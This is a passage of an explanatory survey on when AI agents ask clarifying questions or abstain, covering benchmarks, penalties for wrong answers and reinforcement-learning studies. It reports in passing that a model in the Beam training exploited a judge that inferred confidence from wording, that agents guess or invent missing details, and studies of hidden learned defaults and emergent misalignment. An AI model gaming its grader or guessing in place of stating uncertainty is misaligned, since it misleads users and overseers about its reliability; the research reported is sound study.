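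Gulati and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm PwC, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 of the LHAW versions and disabled the agents' ability to ask. Instead, the software supplied the missing detail at a fixed point, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned" followed by the file format. The points were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the number of steps that the task takes with complete instructions. The table shows Pass@3, in percent, for two kinds of gap on two benchmarks:

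| Missing detail | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, programming | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, programming | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but after 30% most of the benefit was gone. These tasks take only 6 to 20 steps, so a wrong start uses up much of the time available. On the programming tasks, late clarification kept much more of its value, and even clarification after 90% of the work was clearly better than none.

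Gulati and colleagues write in their summary that an answer after the midpoint of a task leaves an agent worse off than no answer. Their table supports this only weakly, and only for the tool-use tasks, where the clearest drop is from 33% to 25%. Each row covers 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little. On a third benchmark, of office tasks, the agents mostly failed even with complete instructions, and timing made no clear difference.

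Late answers also lead to more discarded work. In the office tasks, an agent with complete instructions would have skipped 0% of the earlier steps when the answer came 10% of the way through the task, and about 22% when it came 90% of the way through. In the programming tasks, the number of such steps rose from 0.7 to 10.4. Some of them may have been useful exploration, so these figures are upper limits on the discarded work.

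The advice to ask early conflicts with HiL-Bench's finding that many gaps are invisible at first. An agent can reduce the conflict by reading the relevant files and checking the goal before it changes anything. The agents in the PwC study tended to ask late or not at all. In 100 sessions per model on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11%, though the two models differ in many other ways.

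### A helpful human who is always there

HiL-Bench's instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't settle something by itself, so the test measures whether agents ask well after being told to ask. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of task in commercial coding products with their default instructions. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, passed 7% of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.7, passed 3%. On the leaderboard, which runs both models in a standard research setup, GPT-5.5 passes about 40% and Claude Opus 4.7 about 42%. One reason for the gap is that some products discourage or block questions once the agent has started to write code.

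The researchers then added detailed guidance on when and how to ask, along with a separate tool for asking. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Warning Codex that it would fail the task if it did not ask raised its number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded less to such warnings and more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. It therefore helps to tell an agent to ask, but the same wording won't work equally well in every product.

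The simulated human is also easier to question than a real colleague. It replies at once, always knows the answer and never gets annoyed, whereas a real colleague may be asleep, not know the answer or get it wrong. When the agent asks about something that isn't a planted gap, the simulated human replies "irrelevant question", so the agent can infer that it can move on.

Simulated users with more freedom have other faults. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of their answers added details that were not part of the task, and 9% contradicted it. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other cases in which the agent asked a question. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024. All four attempts failed, while an agent that received the original request and asked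 nothing passed. These wrong answers are a defect of the simulation, but they show that an agent should check an answer against what it has found.

An agent can also succeed without asking a question it should have asked. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that see a user's surroundings from a first-person view and select items on a website. On tasks that called for clarification, 20 of 23 successes by the model labeled Terra came while at least two items still fitted the request, as did 18 of 21 by Gemini. Only one success by each model followed a clarifying answer. These agents mostly guessed and were lucky, and an ordinary pass rate counts such guesses as successes. HiL-Bench avoids this problem by planting gaps that are very hard to guess.

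### How often deployed agents ask

Data from real use show how often agents stop, but not whether they should have. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on those complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. One would expect this from an agent with some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers.

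Most of these stops had nothing to do with unclear instructions. Claude itself sorted the reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
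| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply context or corrections. Some of these interruptions probably concerned gaps that Claude should have asked about, but the data don't distinguish them from interruptions to fix ordinary mistakes. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, even though they let Claude act without approval more often. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

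In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the most common type of user keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects what the agent produces. Another type makes vague requests and leaves the decisions to the agent. Users who correct the agent closely will catch many of its wrong guesses even if it asks them nothing, while those who make vague requests depend much more on it to notice what is missing and are less likely to see when it has guessed.

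## How scoring and training favour guessing or abstaining

An agent that guesses at a missing detail may be doing what earned the best scores during its development. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text, produces some errors of this kind, and that the usual way of grading models causes them to persist afterward.

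### Errors that start in pretraining

A base model learns to reproduce the statistics of its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. The proof uses the model as a classifier:

1. Take a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random but plausible errors.
2. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off.
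3. Compare how often this classifier is wrong with how often the model's own text is wrong.

The result is a lower limit on errors in the model's text:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid responses to a question and $|E|$ the number of wrong ones. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is about 0.005. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. Pretraining pushes it toward zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. If $\delta$ is negligible and the classifier gets 10% of the statements wrong, at least 19.5% of the model's responses will be wrong.

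Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. For such facts, the theorem puts a base model's minimum error rate at roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. As with species in the ecologists' method, facts seen only once indicate how many are missing from the text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem that did not cover prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

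This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text. Later training could therefore remove these errors in principle.

### The score for "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models answer the same 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model abstains, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. The model that guesses scores 64 and the one that abstains scores 60, even though the guesses include 36 wrong answers.

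Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale, but may rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for a clarifying question either. Letting the model search the web doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search fails.

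The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - L(1-p) = (1+L)\,p - L$$

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The table works this out for three penalties:

| Penalty $L$ | Answer if $p$ is above | Expected score at $p$ = 60% | At $p$ = 80% | At $p$ = 95% |
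|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

At 80% confidence, a model should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 3, but abstain if it is 9. The rule dates from 1970 and is usually named after its author, Chow. It has the same form as the rule for deciding when to ask a clarifying question, except that the model abstains instead of asking.

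Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the required confidence and the penalty for mistakes. For example, the instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses 9 points. (For a 75% threshold they list a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) If the instructions don't state the penalty, no single model can do best under every possible penalty. They would also rather change the major benchmarks than add new hallucination tests, because the many tests that reward guessing would outweigh the new ones.

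The incentive to guess follows from the arithmetic of scoring, but that arithmetic doesn't show how much of today's hallucination the incentive causes. Evidence on that comes from how abstention changes when developers train models for correct answers, and from what happens when they penalize wrong answers during training.

### AbstentionBench

In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones, and ran 20 models on them. They describe six situations in which a model should abstain:

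| Situation | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a key detail |
| Underspecified intent | The question itself leaves open what the user wants |

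The definition of abstention is broad and includes expressing uncertainty, adding caveats and pointing out what makes the question unanswerable. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A small Llama model judges the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Abstention results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models did hardly any better, with Llama versions of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters averaging nearly the same. More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. They abstained more often on math problems with missing information but less often on questions about recent events.

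The clearest evidence that training can favour guessing comes from reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1 with versions of the same models that lacked the reasoning training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often invented the missing details, or expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A larger reasoning budget generally made abstention worse.

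The Tülu 3 models provide similar evidence, and their developers released a copy after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. Training on example responses and human preferences improved abstention in several situations, though not when the context was underspecified. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention, much as similar training had made Qwen3-8B more overconfident. But the 24% figure is an average over only two models, and all the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025. More recent models have changed too much for these figures to describe them, and at least one developer now trains explicitly against the problem.

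### What happens when the penalty becomes a reward

The obvious next step is to train a model with the penalty, so that it learns to abstain below the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, using school math problems. Before training, its answers were right 70.1% of the time. For a model with that accuracy on every problem, answering and abstaining pay equally when the penalty is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties on both sides of this critical value:

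| Penalty as a multiple of the critical value | Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems on which the trained model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (two runs) | 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 | 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 4 (two runs) | 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more in both |

At both high and low penalties, the model mostly learned to treat all problems the same way instead of abstaining selectively. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained on every problem that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model that followed the threshold would have kept answering those. At 0.8 times the critical value, it still answered most of the problems it usually got wrong.

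The training method explains part of this. It samples eight replies to each problem and makes a reply more likely if it scored above the group's average. With a penalty of 9.4 for wrong answers, an answer that is right 70% of the time scores −2.1 on average, so "I don't know" usually scores higher. But each update also changes how the model treats other problems, including ones it should answer.

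The run at 1.25 times the critical value should also have stopped answering, but within 40 steps the model's accuracy on the problems it answered passed the required 75%. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which the model has to become accurate enough for answering to score better than abstaining before it stops answering. At the highest penalty, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, below the required 90%.

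### Why a model gets stuck abstaining

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the collapse lasts. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The table gives the average score per question:

| Policy | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.10 | −1.48 |
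| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The last policy is best at both penalties, but it requires the model to distinguish easy questions from hard ones, which it does poorly early in training. With a penalty of 4.5, the heavy losses on hard questions make the model less likely to answer in general, so it stops answering the easy questions too.

The model then has trouble recovering. If it answers with probability $a$, the strength of the training signal for answering is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Developers usually add a second signal that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but Che and colleagues prove that the standard version shrinks by the same factor. The average reward still climbs from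 −1.48 toward 0, so anyone watching only that curve would think training was going well.

They confirmed this with another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a mix of trivia questions designed to make answering everything a losing policy. On 500 questions the model was good at, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. It was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer, so it had not lost the knowledge. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, but it began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

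These experiments used small models and deliberately difficult mixtures. Che and colleagues point out that two published successes with such rewards used a penalty of only 1 and may have used questions on which answering scored better overall than abstaining. The risk is greatest when a developer wants high accuracy and the model still gets many questions wrong, which is also when abstention would be most useful.

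### Proposed repairs

One proposal is to start with a mild penalty for wrong answers and raise it once the model is accurate enough for answering to be worthwhile at the harsher level. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this kind of schedule on logic puzzles but not on abstention; the easy option was an unproved claim instead of "I don't know". After a generous first phase, the model still gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time under a stricter reward. The same reward had reduced an untrained copy's rate to between 4% and 15%.

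Che and colleagues prefer to take abstention out of training altogether. The model always answers and also produces a confidence $c$. Its reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only after training does the system withhold answers whose confidence is below the threshold. The training signal can't die out, because every question produces an answer and a rating.

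The weight $\alpha$ must be greater than 1. Without the first term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence gets an average reward of 0.79, but it could raise that to 1 by always giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With $\alpha$ at 2, the first model averages 1.39 and the one that is always wrong still gets 1.

On the same question mix, this training raised the share of questions the small model answered from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. After training, the larger model answered 98% of the questions with 94% accuracy. The confidence came from a probe on the hidden states, and the experiments did not test whether confidence stated in text would work as well.

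Another problem is that GRPO, a training algorithm many developers use, can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with two abstentions and two wrong answers, the rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1 if the penalty is 1, and 0, 0, −9 and −9 if it is 9. After the division, both groups have the same values: 1, 1, −1 and −1. Che and colleagues show that when answers become rare, GRPO behaves as if the penalty were 1, whatever the developer has set. It then encourages answers that are right 60% of the time, even if the developer wanted 90%.

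*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) removed this division to train one model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests. In an earlier attempt that failed, the model abstained equally often whatever the target. Removing the division restores the effect of large penalties but also lets them dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets. For a target of 90%, the rewards for a right answer, an abstention and an error go from 1, 0 and −9 to 0.1, 0 and −0.9. The confidence threshold for answering stays the same because all three rewards are scaled by the same factor.

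As the user's stated accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the target, but stating one did not guarantee that accuracy, since 81% is well below the 90% requested.

The reward for abstaining can also vary by question. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models that answer from retrieved documents, adjusts the reward according to how often the model's other replies to the same question are right. If most are right, abstaining was probably unnecessary.

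### Beam

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of training in a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Doubling these rewards and subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 and −1, so this is the rule with a penalty of 1. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%.

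The developers put most of their work into choosing the questions. The model rarely abstained at first, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behavior that never occurs, so they first trained it on a small set of examples, about two thirds of them abstentions. They took the abstentions from questions that an earlier version of Beam never got right in many attempts, and the answers from questions it never got wrong. For the reinforcement learning, they dropped questions on which all 16 sampled replies earned the same reward, and balanced the rest across difficulty levels. These questions made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning tasks. The balance, the mild penalty and the small share may all have helped to prevent a collapse, though the report doesn't include separate tests of them.

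Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed roughly constant. Reflection AI notes that the training taught the model no new facts and only changed when it answers. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that more reasoning led to more wrong answers, and Beam showed the same effect, but training reduced it. Before this training, Beam gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained at low effort. Afterward, the figure was 12%.

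The developers had first tried a finer scale, with separate rewards for confident and hedged answers. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. They then switched to three outcomes and counted hedged answers as abstentions. They also found that training on tasks that required follow-up questions made the model ask needless ones in ordinary conversation, which they reduced with another penalty. Training can therefore make a model ask too often as well as too rarely, while the 2016 agenda's second test requires it to ask only when needed. A 50% threshold is far too low for the third test, which allows no serious mistakes.

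### AA-Omniscience and the current leaders

Some public tests now deduct points for errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks factual questions in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Its score runs from −100 to 100 and equals the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer costs nothing, so this too is a penalty of 1. A second measure is the hallucination rate:

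$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}$$

This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, not by the total number of answers.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores without any change in the models. Some of the remaining questions are public and the rest are private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points, so models don't seem to have gained much from training on the public ones.

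Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 at its highest reasoning setting, and also has the highest accuracy, 79%. It scores 65 and 64 at the next two settings. This is a large advance over the benchmark's 2025 results, in which at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models scored below zero, according to Che and colleagues. A score below zero means that a model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

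Other models have the lowest hallucination rates, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both at 4% and LFM3-1.7B next at 8%. LFM3-1.7B is tiny by current standards and probably knows few of the answers, so it must decline most of the questions it can't answer. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and scores 67, so about 12% of its answers are wrong and about 9% are partial or declined. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 12/21, or 57%.

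The next table compares it with three invented models on 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, approximately | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |
| Knows half and rarely guesses | 50 | 2 | 48 | 48 | 4% |
| Declines almost everything | 5 | 4 | 91 | 1 | 4% |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The two models with a rate of 4% differ greatly in usefulness, but only their accuracy shows this. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If a model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 refusals learns the answers to 30 of the questions it refused, its rate goes from 20% to 50%, although it still gives only 10 wrong answers.

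The score is also limited because a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer suits users who would accept an answer that is barely more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2's answers would score about 79 − 108, or −29, which is worse than declining every question, while the invented model that knows half the answers would score 32. Claude might well abstain more often if the instructions stated the higher penalty, as in the kind of test Kalai and colleagues asked for.

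## Examples and training data that fit several rules

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. But the tank classifier had no evidence that its rule might be wrong, because the rule fitted every picture. The same problem can arise when a user gives a language model a few examples instead of describing the task. The request may be clear even though the examples fit more than one rule.

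### A prompt that fits two rules

Suppose a user gives a model four labeled sentences and asks for the label of a fifth:

| Sentence | Subject | Place | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse is in the library. | human | indoors | X |
| The fox is in the forest. | animal | outdoors | Y |
| The pilot is in the kitchen. | human | indoors | X |
| The goat is in the valley. | animal | outdoors | Y |
| The fox is in the library. | animal | indoors | ? |

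The rules "X means a human" and "X means indoors" both fit the labeled sentences. But the sentence about the fox in the library is Y under the human rule and X under the indoors rule.

*Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) defines a rival rule as one that matches the true rule on every example but not on the test input. The chance that a rule is a rival depends on how often it differs from the true rule. Suppose a prompt shows eight of 20 possible inputs at random and tests a ninth. A rule that differs on 10 of the 20 has about a 0.03% chance of fitting all eight examples and then getting the test wrong. For a rule that differs on only 2, the chance is about 6%. Random examples are therefore good at exposing rules that are often wrong but poor at exposing rules that are rarely wrong, even though the rare errors may be serious.

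### Why agreement between samples can mislead

Suppose a model favors the human rule over the indoors rule 90 to 10 before it sees any data. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the examples $D$:

$$\frac{P(\text{human} \mid D)}{P(\text{indoors} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{human})}{P(\text{indoors})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{human})}{P(D \mid \text{indoors})} = 9 \times 1$$

The last factor is 1 because both rules predict the labels equally well, so the split stays at 90 to 10 whether the prompt has four such examples or four thousand.

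The model answers Y 90% of the time when asked about the fox in the library. The semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split, and all ten samples agree about a third of the time. If the model favors the human rule 99 to 1, the entropy is 0.06 and all ten samples agree 90% of the time. These samples look like those of a model that has learned the answer, although the examples don't determine it. A KWIK learner would ask, because both rules still fit the examples.

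One or two examples that the two rules label differently should reverse the preference for the human rule. Suppose the user labels the fox in the library X, and the model assigns a 5% chance to each label being wrong. The odds for the human rule fall from 9:1 to about 0.47:1, which gives the indoors rule a probability of 68%. A second such example raises it to 98%.

### AmbiBench

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a benchmark built from sentences like these. Its six features form three pairs, such as the subject and the place. In the first experiment, a model saw two labeled sentences in which the paired features coincided, then had to label a third in which they did not. Each model received 720 prompts with an instruction that named the relevant feature and 720 with an instruction that did not.

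When the instruction didn't name the feature, nothing in the prompt settled the answer, and people and many models scored about 50%. People were always right on negation, however, apparently because "not" is an obvious word to look for. When the instruction named the feature, people were almost perfect and two large OpenAI models trained with human feedback came close, but the other models did poorly.

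In the second experiment, the two features varied independently over 20 sentences, and the correct label followed each guess. After the first sentence, each new one has a 50% chance of showing which rule is correct. The chance that more than one rule still fits is therefore about 6% after five sentences and two in a million after 20. One of the OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, beat the human participants, but every model did considerably worse than an ideal learner.

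Fine-tuning a base model on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks raised its performance on the other two to the level of text-davinci-002. Fine-tuning on the same number of unambiguous prompts made no difference. Even models that labeled examples well often couldn't name the feature they were using, so asking a model for its rule was an unreliable way to check which rule it used.

All these models are obsolete. AmbiBench measured how quickly a model finds the rule once the examples fit only one. It didn't test whether a model notices when the examples fit several rules, and it gave models no way to flag a problem.

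Tamkin and colleagues also tried a more realistic case. An employee shows text-davinci-002 two commands that create online storage for people with Japanese names, both in a data center region in Japan, and then asks for one for Margaret Richards. The two examples don't settle whether the region should always be Japan or depend on the person's name. The model sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region, and it chose another region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. The employee might never notice which region it chose in a long command with many settings.

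### Which rule a model prefers

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured which of two features a model relies on when both fit its examples. They gave two GPT-3 models 16 examples in which the features coincided, then tested them on 1,200 cases in which the features implied different labels. In one prompt, the positive reviews were all about films and the negative ones all about restaurants. Both models strongly favored sentiment over topic, so they tended to give a positive restaurant review the same label as the positive film reviews.

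On tasks that compare two texts, the base model tended to rely on superficial features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 relied on meaning. Neither model had a clear preference between a comment's toxicity and features such as the religion it mentioned.

The researchers then tried to steer text-davinci-002 toward the feature it favored less. The table shows how often it followed that feature, averaged over all the tasks:

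| Help in the prompt | Followed the intended feature |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Half of the examples separate the features | 51.6% |
| An instruction names the feature | 54.7% |
| The labels are words that hint at the feature | 54.9% |
| An explanation follows each example | 64.3% |

Eight examples that separate the rules should be more than enough for an ideal learner, but the model followed the intended rule only about half of the time. The prompt was no longer ambiguous, so the failures came from the strength of the model's default. Newer models do use such evidence. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) found that models with 30 and 235 billion parameters were consistently more accurate with examples that identify the rule than with ambiguous ones, and that the gap generally grew with the number of examples.

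### Finding the case that separates the rules

Active learning comes closest to the 2016 proposal. The system itself chooses which cases a person should label:

1. The developer trains the model on a small labeled set.
2. The model goes through a pool of unlabeled cases, and the software picks those on which its top label has the lowest probability.
3. A person labels these cases, and the developer trains the model again.

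Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested this on four datasets in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*. One dataset contains pictures of landbirds and waterbirds, and in 95% of the training pictures the bird appears on the matching background. A classifier could do well by recognizing water, much as the tank classifier recognized sunshine. When a pretrained image model chose which pictures to have labeled, it picked far more of the mismatched ones than random selection would. It needed a fifth as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy, and with equal numbers of labels it was 11 percentage points more accurate. The benefits were smaller on the other datasets, where random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels.

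The same kinds of network gained nothing, or got worse, without pretraining. Pretraining probably helped because the pretrained networks' internal activity already distinguished the type of bird from the background. *Plex* (2022) also found that active learning works better with pretrained models, where it reduced the number of labels needed by 20% to 30%.

The method works only if the pool contains a separating case and the model has low confidence in its answer for that case. The army's researchers might not have had either. If a model has 99% confidence in the background rule, it will classify a waterbird on land with high confidence, and the method will never select that case.

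When examples fit several rules, a language model can invent its own test cases, but it may invent the wrong ones. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a psychology experiment from 1960. A model sees three numbers that fit four possible rules. In each of 45 turns, it guesses the hidden rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit. It learns most from numbers that would disprove a wrong guess, but models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess.

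With reasoning turned on, the open model Qwen3-32B chose numbers that contradicted its guess in about one test in eight and found the rule in 41% of games. When the prompt told it to reverse some property of its previous numbers, it chose such numbers in about one test in three and found the rule in 61% of games. Prompts of this kind raised the average success rate of six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on a similar game with words and concluded that reasoning models were generally better, but that none came close to the best possible play.

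### Asking people about their preferences

If the rule is what a particular person wants, only that person can supply the labels. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers on new cases. The 388 participants included comparison groups who labeled examples or wrote a paragraph describing their preferences.

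GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and yes/no questions did better in every domain, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". People don't always know their own rule until they see a case that tests it, so a written instruction can be as incomplete as a set of examples.

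GPT-4 was not given a method for working out which question would be most informative, but later systems calculate this. *BED-LLM* (2025) did so to learn the film tastes of 200 simulated users, and its recommendations got higher ratings than those from plain prompting. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) first learns how preferences correlate across people, so one answer also gives information about questions it hasn't asked. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) reports better early recommendations for simulated investors than earlier methods gave.

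Simulated users may be good enough for films and investments. When Li and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated people, the substitution worked well for articles and email addresses but not for the moral question, the domain closest to the values that MIRI's researchers expected machines would need to learn.

### When the ambiguity is in the training data

A model can reread the examples in its prompt, compare the rules that fit them and ask the user, but it may fail to do so. *Ambig-DS* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that had to forecast bicycle rentals from a table with anonymized columns. When the task didn't specify the target, the agent chose a plausible but wrong one, and its score fell from 0.937 to 0.692, even though it had all the information it needed to notice the problem.

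A model usually can't check which rules fit its training data, because it no longer has the data. It is left with a default rule and no record of the other rules that would have fitted.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, produced such defaults deliberately. They trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to choose ships for trading runs in an invented world. One copy had first read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another had read about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both copies then received 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. The researchers tested them on cases in which the motives conflict:

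| Earlier documents | Followed them after ambiguous examples only | After 2% of examples favored the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The copies learned opposite rules from the ambiguous examples because they had been trained on different documents beforehand. It took only 164 opposing examples to overturn or erase the default. Yet in conversation, the answers of the charter model that had seen those examples still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as those of the charter model that hadn't, so asking about its motives would not have shown a developer which rule it now followed.

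Models may also generalize in ways that don't correspond to a choice between two simple rules. Fine-tuning data made up of insecure code, for example, fits both a narrow habit of writing such code and a broad tendency to behave badly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the broad tendency in GPT-4o but consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared late in training, after the model had learned the coding task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that how badly a model behaves on a prompt depends largely on how closely the prompt resembles the training data, and that the model doesn't take on a different character.

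### Reward models that share mistakes

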